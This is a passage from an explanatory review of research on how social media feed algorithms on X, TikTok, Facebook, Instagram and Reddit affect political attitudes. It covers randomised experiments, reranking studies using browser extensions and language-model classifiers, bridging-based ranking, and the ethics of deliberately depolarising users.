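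X's published weights show how such a small share of activity could matter. Out of 1,000 interactions, 68 would be replies. If the other 932 were all likes, with a weight of 0.5, they would contribute 466 points. At a weight of 13.5, the later of the two reply weights known from 2023, the replies would contribute 918 points, or about two-thirds of the total. At the August 2026 weight of 5, they would contribute 340 points, or 42%. This is only a rough guide, since the formula applies the weights to predicted actions and some of the other interactions were reposts, which count for more than likes. X also had not published the weights it was using in autumn 2024.

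The effect was stronger for Democrats. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, the researchers say that the content X amplified was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. They attribute this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. Epstein was more cautious, telling 404 Media that X might also have more right-wing content and that he did not want to speculate. His caution seems right, because Democrats on a platform with many right-wing posts would see more posts they object to, even if they were no quicker to argue than Republicans.

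The study was observational, so it cannot prove that replies caused the misalignment. Researchers could test this better by asking a random half of the participants to stop replying to posts they disliked and checking whether their feeds changed. They could do this without X's help.

The Stanford researchers' remedy is a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by values the user chooses. In work by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues on this kind of re-ranking, participants built feeds that reflected the values they wanted. Re-ranking would address a mismatch between values and engagement, but Epstein accepts that it could also produce feeds that only echo a person's tastes. It would not necessarily make a feed fairer to the parties either, since people who share values may also share a party.

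### X's answer about the reply predictor

X did not respond when 404 Media asked for comment, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the diagnosis in a post on X. He wrote that the reply predictor, the part of the model that estimates how likely a user is to reply, had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger). He said that angry replies had led X to show people more such posts and that the company knew this, but that this was "no longer true". In the previous month, apparently July 2026, the company had given the predictor a 15-fold boost for posts by a user's friends, which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

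The August weights support part of this claim, but a reply between people who follow each other has a weight of 20 and an ordinary reply has a weight of 5, so the first counts four times as much, not 15. Bier may have meant that X added 15 to the weight, or he may have been describing an earlier version. An ordinary reply still outweighs a like, so X has not stopped favouring replies.

The boost could push ragebait down the feed. The invented "traitors" post from the first section scores 0.44 with the August weights. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. It scores 0.20 with the ordinary reply weight, below the "traitors" post, and 0.65 with the friend weight, above it. But if a friend wrote the "traitors" post, its score would rise to 1.64. The change therefore favours friends' posts over strangers', and it favours calm posts over angry ones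 only if people's friends are calmer than strangers.

No outside evidence confirms the size of the reduction. Epstein and colleagues collected their data almost two years before the change, so their results can't be used to check Bier's figure. They could repeat the study with the same extension and compare the results with 2024. Until someone does, the study is best read as evidence of how X worked in autumn 2024, and Bier's statement as an unusual admission that the company had seen the same problem.

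### Why exposure does not establish persuasion or intent

Researchers can use test accounts to record what TikTok recommends, but they cannot infer from the number of partisan videos in a feed how it affects people's attitudes. A Democrat who sees attacks on her party might come to doubt it, become angrier with Republicans, or scroll past. To find out which, researchers have to assign feeds to people and measure their attitudes. Nature Asia reports that when researchers did this on X, people who received the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative policy priorities.

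The TikTok accounts also lasted only a week. TikTok had little data on them beyond their training, while it has years of data on many of its users. Political content in the trained accounts' feeds rose sharply after training, then declined but stayed above the control group's level. The skew might shrink further as the system learned more about a person, or grow if that person reacted strongly to attacks.

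Audits also reveal little about why a platform treats two parties differently. Suppose an engineer at one company raises the score of Republican videos by a fixed amount on the owner's orders. At another company, nobody adjusts the scores, but the model has learned that young viewers watch those videos for longer. If the effects were the same size, test accounts on the two platforms would record the same feeds. Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the skew they found came from deliberate design, from the system's response to the available content, or from both. Showing that anyone had captured the feed would require other evidence.

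Timing can provide some of that evidence, because a sudden change on a known date has fewer possible explanations than a steady lean. Researchers have reported such a jump in views of Elon Musk's own posts. On TikTok, both groups' feeds gradually became more partisan during the campaign, the Republican ones more so, but both parties were also posting more about the election at the time. The team had planned to continue until after the inauguration in January 2025, when the American government's action against TikTok briefly interrupted the service. A change in the skew around that date would have been informative. But after 11 November TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts, and the researchers could not collect any more data.

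## Experiments that switch a feed algorithm on or off

The largest experiments that randomly assigned feeds to real users ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election and found no effect on political attitudes. A smaller experiment on X in 2023 found an effect, but only among people who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one.

### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

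Meta, which owns both platforms, ran the experiments with a team of academics from late September to late December 2020. According to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a news article from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, the academics proposed the research questions. Meta could reject a question only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor the findings.

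| Change to the feed | Participants | What people saw | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content; on Facebook, less uncivil content | None detected |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources | None detected, but news knowledge fell |
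| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 36.2% of content from like-minded sources, against 53.7% in the control group | None detected on eight measures |

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the chronological feed in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. People who received it spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The feed did not significantly change their dislike of the other party or the distance between the two sides on policy. It contained fewer insults but more content from untrustworthy sources, so it was not clearly better for civic information.

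Andrew Guess also led the study of reshared posts, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023). Critics often blame resharing for spreading falsehoods, and removing reshares did reduce the untrustworthy news people saw, but it also left them knowing less about current events. Guess's explanation, in the Princeton SPIA article, is that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

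The third experiment tested the idea that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) used Facebook's software to predict each user's politics, then moved posts from friends, pages and groups with the same leaning down the feed. On a typical day, a person in the control group saw 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while a person in the treated group saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources. Most of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning, and content from the opposing side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. People in the treated group became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

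Seven of the eight effects on attitudes were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. The effects may have been small partly because political content changed little. Politics made up about 7% of what the median American user saw on Facebook. At that rate, the 51 like-minded items that disappeared each day would have included three or four about politics.

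A fourth experiment from the project, reported in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), cut people's exposure on both platforms by about 70% for sources that repeatedly published misinformation. There was again no measurable effect, even among people who had previously seen a lot of misinformation.

These experiments give good reason to doubt that a quick change to the feed will make people less hostile. They are weaker evidence about how people came to hold their attitudes, because nearly everyone in them had used the platforms before. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot capture the effects of years of use. For ethical reasons, they also only reduced like-minded content, and increasing it might do more harm than reducing it does good.

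The experiments also changed the feeds of thousands of volunteers on Facebook, which had 231 million monthly users in the United States. An experiment on individuals doesn't measure how politicians, publishers and the volunteers' friends might change what they post or share if Facebook changed its ranking for everyone.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

While the experiments were running, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. The control group in the chronological-feed experiment used Facebook's normal algorithm, so the changes affected what the chronological feed was being compared with.

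Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They argue that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

As a rough calculation, suppose the chronological feed showed 100 untrustworthy items for every 59 in the algorithmic feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied from election day until the end of the experiment, the algorithmic feed would have averaged about 68 items without them. It would then have shown 32% fewer untrustworthy items than the chronological feed, instead of 41% fewer.

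This is only a rough guide because the two teams measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted content from sources with two or more reports for misinformation, while Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in false stories about the election may have hidden part of the fall.

Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* reports that the original study's researchers stand by their process and results. They point out that they had already warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested, and that their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This is a fair answer to the charge of overclaiming, but it does not address the complaint that the ranking system changed partway through without readers knowing.

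The argument has since widened to whether academics should work with platforms on these terms. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two members of the Meta project, objects that researchers who depend on a company's data and classification software cannot fully check what they are given. It also says that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. Bagchi and colleagues add that the academics had preregistered their experiment, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could therefore improve its feed during the study, though Bagchi and colleagues do not show that Meta did so for this reason.

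The dispute mainly limits how far the results on attitudes apply. If Facebook's usual algorithm made people more hostile than the emergency version did, the experiment would have underestimated the benefit of leaving the usual one. Nobody outside Meta can check this, because the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public.

### Turning the algorithm on at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran their experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, without X's help. In July 2023 they recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to the "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. They paid participants to stay on that feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

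X let users choose between the feeds, and 24% of participants had been using the chronological one before the study. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one turning the algorithm on for some chronological users and the other turning it off for some algorithmic users. The rest of each group kept their existing feed.

| Feed before the study | Assigned feed | People | Republican policy priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
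|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 580 | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 1,918 | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 1,841 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Republican policy priorities are issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Slightly fewer people answered the questions about Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. The people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently from the other three groups, whose answers were similar. After seven weeks with the algorithm, former chronological users answered much like people who had used it all along.

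Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which guards against picking out a chance result from a long list. Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on this index (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). On the individual questions, this is about five to seven people in every hundred.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved 0.02 standard deviations, again in the conservative direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If turning the algorithm on and off had equal and opposite effects, turning it off should have moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the liberal direction. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for turning it off, so a liberal shift that large is very unlikely. The asymmetry is therefore more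 than a difference in statistical significance.

Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty. People who turned the algorithm on did not come to dislike Democrats more or call themselves Republicans more often. A feed can evidently shift opinions in one party's favour without making its users more hostile, so a study that measured only hostility would have missed that shift.

The switch-on result comes from 1,206 people, about a quarter of the sample. The researchers relied on most participants to report whether they had kept to their assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7%, against 20.9% of the others), although the researchers' checks suggest this does not explain the result. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats changed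 little, but the groups are too small to be sure.

### How followed accounts could make the effect last

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm introduces people to accounts they then choose to follow. Suppose a woman with a chronological feed turns on the algorithm, sees posts from conservative activists she has never heard of, and follows five of them. If she later turns it off, those five accounts will still be in her feed. Someone who has used the algorithm for years already follows accounts found this way, so turning it off removes much less of what it brought in.

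The researchers collected up to 100 posts from each of the two feeds of participants who installed a browser extension. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The algorithm therefore increased the conservative share more, though liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in the algorithmic feeds. The sources of the posts changed more than their political lean, with news outlets falling from 26.7% to 11.3% of posts and political activists rising from 21.5% to 27.3%.

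Participants who turned the algorithm on also followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. They did not follow significantly more liberal accounts. People who turned it off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

The most direct evidence comes from participants' chronological feeds, which show what they would have seen with the algorithm off. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had turned the algorithm on than for people who had not. There was no such difference before the experiment. The algorithm does not select posts in the chronological feed, so the difference must come from the accounts people followed. But only 599 participants ran the extension at the end. If about a quarter of them had started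 on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, this comparison is based on about 145 people.

Messing, a researcher at New York University, had suggested in a letter to *Science* about Facebook that recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarise the networks people build. The new study adds experimental evidence that an algorithm can change whom people follow.

The study did not show that following the new accounts caused the change in opinions. The algorithmic feed also contained less than half as much material from news outlets, and people might have changed their minds because they saw less news. The study also did not prove that the algorithm's effect lasts, because no participant turned the algorithm on and then off again. That claim depends on combining results from people who turned it on with results from a different group who turned it off.

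If the mechanism is right, the popular safeguard of letting people leave the algorithmic feed would protect those who leave early but do little for those who already follow the accounts it promotes. A platform could help by showing users which accounts they found through recommendations and offering to unfollow them. Making the chronological feed the default for new users would take effect before they follow such accounts, though the Facebook results suggest it might expose them to more untrustworthy content.

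### Reconciling X with Facebook

The proposed mechanism could reconcile the two sets of findings. The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram only turned the algorithm off. If the algorithm had already influenced which pages people followed and which groups they joined, three months without it might not change their attitudes, just as turning it off did not on X. The experiment could therefore have found no effect even if the platforms had considerable political influence.

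Experiments that pay people to stop using Facebook give this explanation some support, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarisation and one from 2020 that lowered reported support for Donald Trump. However, the 2020 result did not meet the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance.

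There is also some evidence against extending the explanation to Facebook. If the algorithm had already had its full effect on long-time users, newer users should have responded more strongly to a change in their feeds. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference by how long people had been on Facebook. Their experiment changed the sources in the feed without turning the algorithm off, so the result is indirect evidence and should lower confidence in the explanation a little.

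The difference between X and Facebook has other possible explanations, and more than one could be true. People who choose a chronological feed may react differently from other users. On X, users had to actively choose that feed, and those who did were older, better educated and more likely to use the site for serious news. Adjusting for such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that they could not adjust for others, such as a wish to control one's own feed. People who have deliberately avoided recommendations might be unusually affected by them.

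The platforms also differed. X's algorithm added posts from strangers, whereas the Facebook feeds in 2020 drew mostly on friends, pages and groups that people had already joined, so they were less likely to introduce anyone new. Facebook's emergency changes may also have made its algorithm unusually mild during the experiment. X's lean to the right might reflect its owner's preferences or the kind of post that did well there in 2023. The researchers collected their data after Elon Musk had bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has since changed its ranking many times. Musk's purchase cannot be the whole explanation, because Twitter's feed had already favoured the right in most of the countries that Huszár and colleagues studied in 2020.

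The results may also differ because the studies would have measured the same change differently. Nyhan and colleagues scored policy opinions by how closely they matched those of a person's own side. If a feed moved liberals and conservatives equally to the right, conservatives would match their side better, liberals would match theirs worse, and the average would not change. This measure could miss part of a shift like the one on X, though not all of it if the shift was mainly among Republicans and independents. Sample size is a less likely explanation, because Nyhan and colleagues had almost twenty times as many participants as the switch-on experiment and could rule out effects as large as 0.12 on their own measures.

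People who turned on X's algorithm also used the site more, so some of the effect may come from spending longer on a political platform. Gauthier and colleagues found that adjusting for use after the experiment made little difference. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the shift may be a by-product of ranking for attention, which happened to promote conservative posts in that setting. This explanation fits the data as well as deliberate favouritism does. If the lean persisted, it would still count as partisan capture by optimisation, but it would not be evidence of anyone's intent.

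It is harder to say whether this was manipulation. Costa's article for Bocconi University, *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, suggests that users changed their views without necessarily realising why. That may be true, but the experiment did not measure whether they would have objected, and some may have been glad to find the activists they followed.

A longer experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers could turn the algorithm on for a large group of chronological-feed users, return a random half to the chronological feed after seven weeks, and remove the newly followed accounts for some of that half. If opinions returned to where they had started only when the accounts were removed, that would be strong evidence for the proposed mechanism. If opinions stayed changed whether or not the accounts were removed, the feed would have had an effect that no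 longer depended on whom people followed.

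## Experiments that change how posts are ranked

Turning off a feed algorithm removes all its effects, good and bad. Researchers can test a narrower change by leaving the algorithm on and moving only certain kinds of post up or down. Two such experiments during the 2024 American election slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties.

### Changing a feed without the platform's help

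Only X can change the code on its own servers, so the researchers reordered posts in users' browsers with an extension, a small program that works much like an ad blocker. When someone opens the "For You" feed, X sends the browser a batch of posts. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and forwards it to the researchers' server. Software there scores the text of each post, usually with a language model, and reorders the posts. The page then displays the new list as if it had come from X.

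Stray and colleagues used this method on Facebook, Reddit and X. Their extension collected the first 50 posts on X and Reddit. On Facebook, which sends posts in small batches, it collected 45 in two steps. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were. The server returned every feed after half a second, including the control group's, so a slower page could not explain any difference between the groups.

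Researchers can run such a test without a company's permission, and the company cannot secretly change the treatment. But researchers can only rearrange posts that the platform has already sent or that they have collected themselves, and the extension doesn't work in a phone app.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users in July and August 2024. They published the results in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) and made the data and analysis code public.

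Their software first picked out political posts. A language model then checked each one for eight attitudes:

- hostility to the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep a social distance from opponents
- biased judgement of politically charged facts

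A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these. About a tenth of the posts in participants' ordinary feeds did.

The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, where a determined user could still find them. In the other, with 529 people, it took hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics from other participants' feeds and added them to the participant's feed. Both experiments lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unaltered for the first three.

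| Compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 points | −2.48 points |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 points | −2.56 points |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 points | +4.38 points |
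| Repost rate (control, then treated) | 0.74%, 0.46% | 0.52%, 1.07% |

The two results on warmth, measured the day after, are each fairly weak alone, since both confidence intervals come close to zero. They are more convincing together, because feelings moved in opposite directions when the researchers changed the feed in opposite directions. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in the final survey, so they were probably short-lived.

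A 23% increase in hostile posts changed feelings by roughly as much as a 91% decrease. Posts that flatter one's own side may have a particularly strong effect, or the first few hostile posts may cause most of the harm, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X, and they suggest that any effect would be small. That seems too confident, because the repost rate doubled when they added hostile posts and fell by more than a third when they moved such posts down. Either difference could be due to chance in an experiment of this size, but a real loss of a third of reposts would matter to a company.

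The participants also saw more politics than typical users, because the researchers accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. This excluded about a quarter of those they screened. People who see little political content have few hostile posts to move up or down in their feeds.

### Ranking by approval across political lines

Pushing hostile posts down leaves open what should take their place. One answer is bridging-based ranking, an approach developed by Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn that favours content approved by people who usually disagree. In its simplest form:

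bridging score = the lower of the two groups' approval rates

Suppose 90% of one party's supporters and 10% of the other's approve of a post mocking a senator, while 45% and 40% approve of a post about hospital waiting times. The mocking post has the higher average approval, 50% against 42.5%, but the hospital post has the higher bridging score, 40% against 10%, because that score is the lower of the two parties' approval rates. Winning over the remaining 10% of the first party's supporters would therefore not raise the mocking post's bridging score.

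The rule penalises true posts that one side rejects. For example, if most of a party's supporters believe that an election was stolen, an accurate post about the count will score badly. Because bridging measures agreement, a civic feed that used it would still need a separate check on accuracy.

X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to posts, relies on a related idea. In a feed, a designer can use people's recorded reactions, have a language model predict those reactions, or look for wording that tends to appear in constructive discussion. People call all of these methods "bridging", although they are quite different.

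### The five rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues held a competition, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, to find rankings worth testing. Judges picked eight finalists from 21 entries. The team tested three of the entries and two rankings of its own, randomly assigning 9,386 participants to one of the five or to an unaltered feed.

The team's own rankers used Perspective, a set of classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit that score the wording of a post. Jigsaw helped pay for this part of the study, and some of its staff worked on it. "Uprank Bridging" sorted posts and comments by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also subtracted points for two groups of negative qualities. One group, divisive rhetoric, includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage,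 and the other includes insults and threats.

score = positive average − ½ × divisive average − ½ × toxic average

With invented classifier scores, the two rankers treat three posts as follows.

| Post | Positive | Divisive | Toxic | Uprank Bridging | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library reopens | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Documented claim that a mayor took bribes | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
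| Rival voters are "traitors" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.60 |

Both rankers put the "traitors" post last. But the second also moves the bribery post below the library post, because the classifiers score anger in the wording regardless of whether the mayor deserves it.

The three competition entries brought in new posts:

- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict party stereotypes, such as a conservative defending abortion rights. GPT-4o selected them and filtered out strongly partisan ones.
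- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with others that GPT-4o-mini expected average Democrats and average Republicans both to find valuable, interesting and engaging. A post needed at least 3 out of 5 for each party, and the lower of its two scores determined its priority.
- "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed. It drew a quarter of them from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

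Of the five, only Diverse Approval is bridging-based ranking in the sense described above, and Thorburn helped to build it. However, it used a language model's guesses about the two parties, and the researchers did not systematically check those guesses against real people. Another finalist team, from the Indiana University research group CNetS, proposed using the range of political views among people who had engaged with a post, but did not test the idea.

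### What the five rankers changed

The table shows effects on polarisation and user experience in standard deviations, and effects on time in minutes per day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
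| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

The pooled fall in polarisation is small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.004 to 0.05. The 1.5-point fall in the thermometer gap is less certain because its interval just includes zero. Around half of the change in the polarisation index came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, so warmth towards the other party probably rose by less than a point.

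Two rankers each had a significant effect, but the experiment could not show they worked better than the other three. Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect. According to the paper's abstract, "bridging content" can improve some outcomes for society, but the results give more support to pushing toxic posts down and adding news than to bridging-based ranking.

Participants spent an average of under six minutes a day on Facebook, so a loss of 0.37 minutes is about 7%. The loss on Reddit and the gain on X were each about 11%. Although the paper's title includes the phrase "without sacrificing engagement", a company that sells advertising would be unlikely to regard the losses on Facebook and Reddit as trivial. The gain on X suggests that its existing ranking wasn't the best even for holding attention.

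The pooled times also need checking. Stray and colleagues report the same figures, to within a thousandth of a minute, for all five rankers as for the two Perspective rankers combined. The simple average of the five separate results for X is an increase of only 0.13 minutes. The pooled figures may describe only the Perspective rankers by mistake, in which case the reported gain on X is too large for the five rankers together.

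Participants also reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether they had recently learned something useful, connected with others, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers account for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, and news is often unpleasant. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had no real chance to test the rankers on users first.

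The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. The lack of effect on news knowledge is surprising, since one ranker did little except add news. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

### From a browser extension to a whole platform

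Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking. They have some reason to, because their participants spent an average of only about nine minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, and their phones still showed them the usual feeds. People in the study by Piccardi and colleagues spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X alone, which might explain why their feelings changed more.

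The study lasted six months, but people also used the new feeds for less time than that, about three or four months, because the rankers started between early September and late October 2024 and the final survey took place in January. The researchers argue that users adjust to a new algorithm in roughly that time. Single treatments, such as a conversation or a video, reduce the thermometer gap by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect fades. A platform can keep a ranking running, so a smaller effect could matter more if it lasted as long as the ranking did.

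Writers' responses are harder to predict. Journalists and politicians had no reason to change their posts for the few thousand readers who used the experiment's extension. If a whole platform rewarded constructive posts, they might write more of them, and users who became less hostile might share less hostile material. But writers might also learn which features raise a post's score from the classifier. An attack that opens with a touching personal story and a few respectful phrases could score well and still leave readers despising the other party.

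The sample raises further doubts. The recruiters screened about 255,000 people, and fewer than 4% were included in the analysis. Even before the heavy dropout later in the study, participants were unusually willing to install research software for a small payment. Democrats and people who leaned Democratic made up 62% of the sample, but this probably matters less because the estimated fall in polarisation was similar for them (0.026) and for everyone else (0.032).

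The experiment also covered Facebook and Reddit, but it provides only weak evidence that re-ranking them reduces hostility. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before treatment, the estimated fall was only 0.015 and could be due to chance.

The team thinks Meta's 2020 experiments found no effect on polarisation because they tested different changes, such as showing posts in chronological order. That may be right, but the two sets of findings hardly conflict. The Facebook study of like-minded sources could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.027.

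### Is deliberate depolarisation manipulation?

These researchers tried to change how people feel about their political opponents, and most participants did not know it. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% said the extension made no difference to their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users "can't notice anything" about the reranking. A critic could reasonably ask whether this is itself manipulation, since people cannot agree to a method they do not know about.

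Stray and colleagues acknowledge that such algorithms raise serious ethical and political questions. They answer that they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce agreement. So they measured hostility, empathy and support for violence, and did not try to bring people's policy opinions closer together.

This is a good answer to the charge that they want everyone to think alike. It is a weaker defence of their methods, since a person can share an aim and still object to somebody pursuing it through her feed without telling her. She might also dispute the aim. Some people think that their opponents deserve hostility, and opposition to cooperation between parties, one of the attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues' classifier detects, can be a matter of principle. Requiring four of the eight attitudes protects most posts of that kind, but somebody still had to decide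 which attitudes to include.

Defenders can reply that no feed is neutral. Engagement ranking also affects attitudes, as the experiment that turned on X's algorithm showed, and hardly anyone specifically agreed to that effect. This weakens the case for leaving engagement ranking alone, but it doesn't entitle a platform to instil any attitude it likes. Piccardi and colleagues used the same software to make people colder towards their opponents as easily as warmer. A government that could define "antidemocratic" for a platform could use the definition to have its critics' posts ranked lower.

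Jia says the researchers removed no posts because they were wary of censorship. Moving a post down is milder than deleting it, but the treated group saw 91% fewer hostile posts, so the practical difference for most readers was small. A platform that adopted the method should at least publish its criteria and report how many posts from each party it moves down.

The benefits are also uncertain. Stray and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation leads people to support violence or undemocratic behaviour. Their experiment reduced polarisation slightly but did not reduce support for violence. If warmer feelings towards political opponents are the only benefit, it is harder to justify changing people's feeds without asking them.

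The experiments are much easier to defend than a platform silently adopting the same ranking, because participants consented. They volunteered, were paid and could uninstall the extension. In the recruitment text for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the researchers said they wanted to "make small changes to which content you see on social media". They described the purpose as studying the effects of social media and trying to improve the user experience, but did not mention political hostility. Participants therefore agreed to a changed feed without knowing that the researchers were trying to change their feelings. Researchers often withhold such details because people who know the hypothesis may give the answers they think the researchers want.

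A platform can describe the ranking in plain words and let people choose it, so it has less excuse for being vague. Some of the Challenge's researchers are doing this with GreenEarth, open-source software that will let users of the social network Bluesky choose or create such feeds. The people who choose a calmer feed may be those who need it least. It is also unknown whether the ranking works as well when people know its purpose. Researchers could test this in the next experiment by telling a random half of the participants what the ranking is for.

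### Letting users set the weights

Users could also decide for themselves what a feed should favour. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a set of 19 sliders, one for each value in Shalom Schwartz's list, running from −1 (show me less) to +1 (show me more). GPT-4o scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the system adds up the results:

score = sum of (slider weight × value score), over all 19 values

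If a user sets "caring" to 1 and "power" to −1, a post that scores 4 for caring and 0 for power gets 4 points, and one that scores 1 for caring and 5 for power gets −4. Unlike X's formula, this one does not predict what the user will click on, but it still reorders only posts that X had selected for them.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise the re-ranked feeds. In the first experiment, 141 people each compared X's ranking of their own feed with a ranking by a value they held strongly, and correctly identified the value-based ranking 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did well with "caring" (90%) but no better than chance with "respect" (47%). In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider later recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who moved several.

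The last figure is a problem for the idea that sliders give people control, because someone who can barely tell her own feed from X's cannot easily notice that a setting has gone wrong or that a company has stopped respecting it. Fewer sliders might give people more control in practice, although some participants were frustrated when they could adjust only a few.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested the sliders in a single session and measured recognition, so it is unknown whether people would keep using such a feed or become less hostile. When participants could adjust all 19 sliders, they tended to choose feeds with more about the welfare of others and less about self-interest. That is encouraging, but people may choose less selfishly in a study than they would at home.

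Sliders also give people much more control than the right to a feed without profiling, which European law gives users of the largest platforms. That right lets people refuse a feed based on a company's predictions about them, but doesn't let them choose what the feed favours instead.

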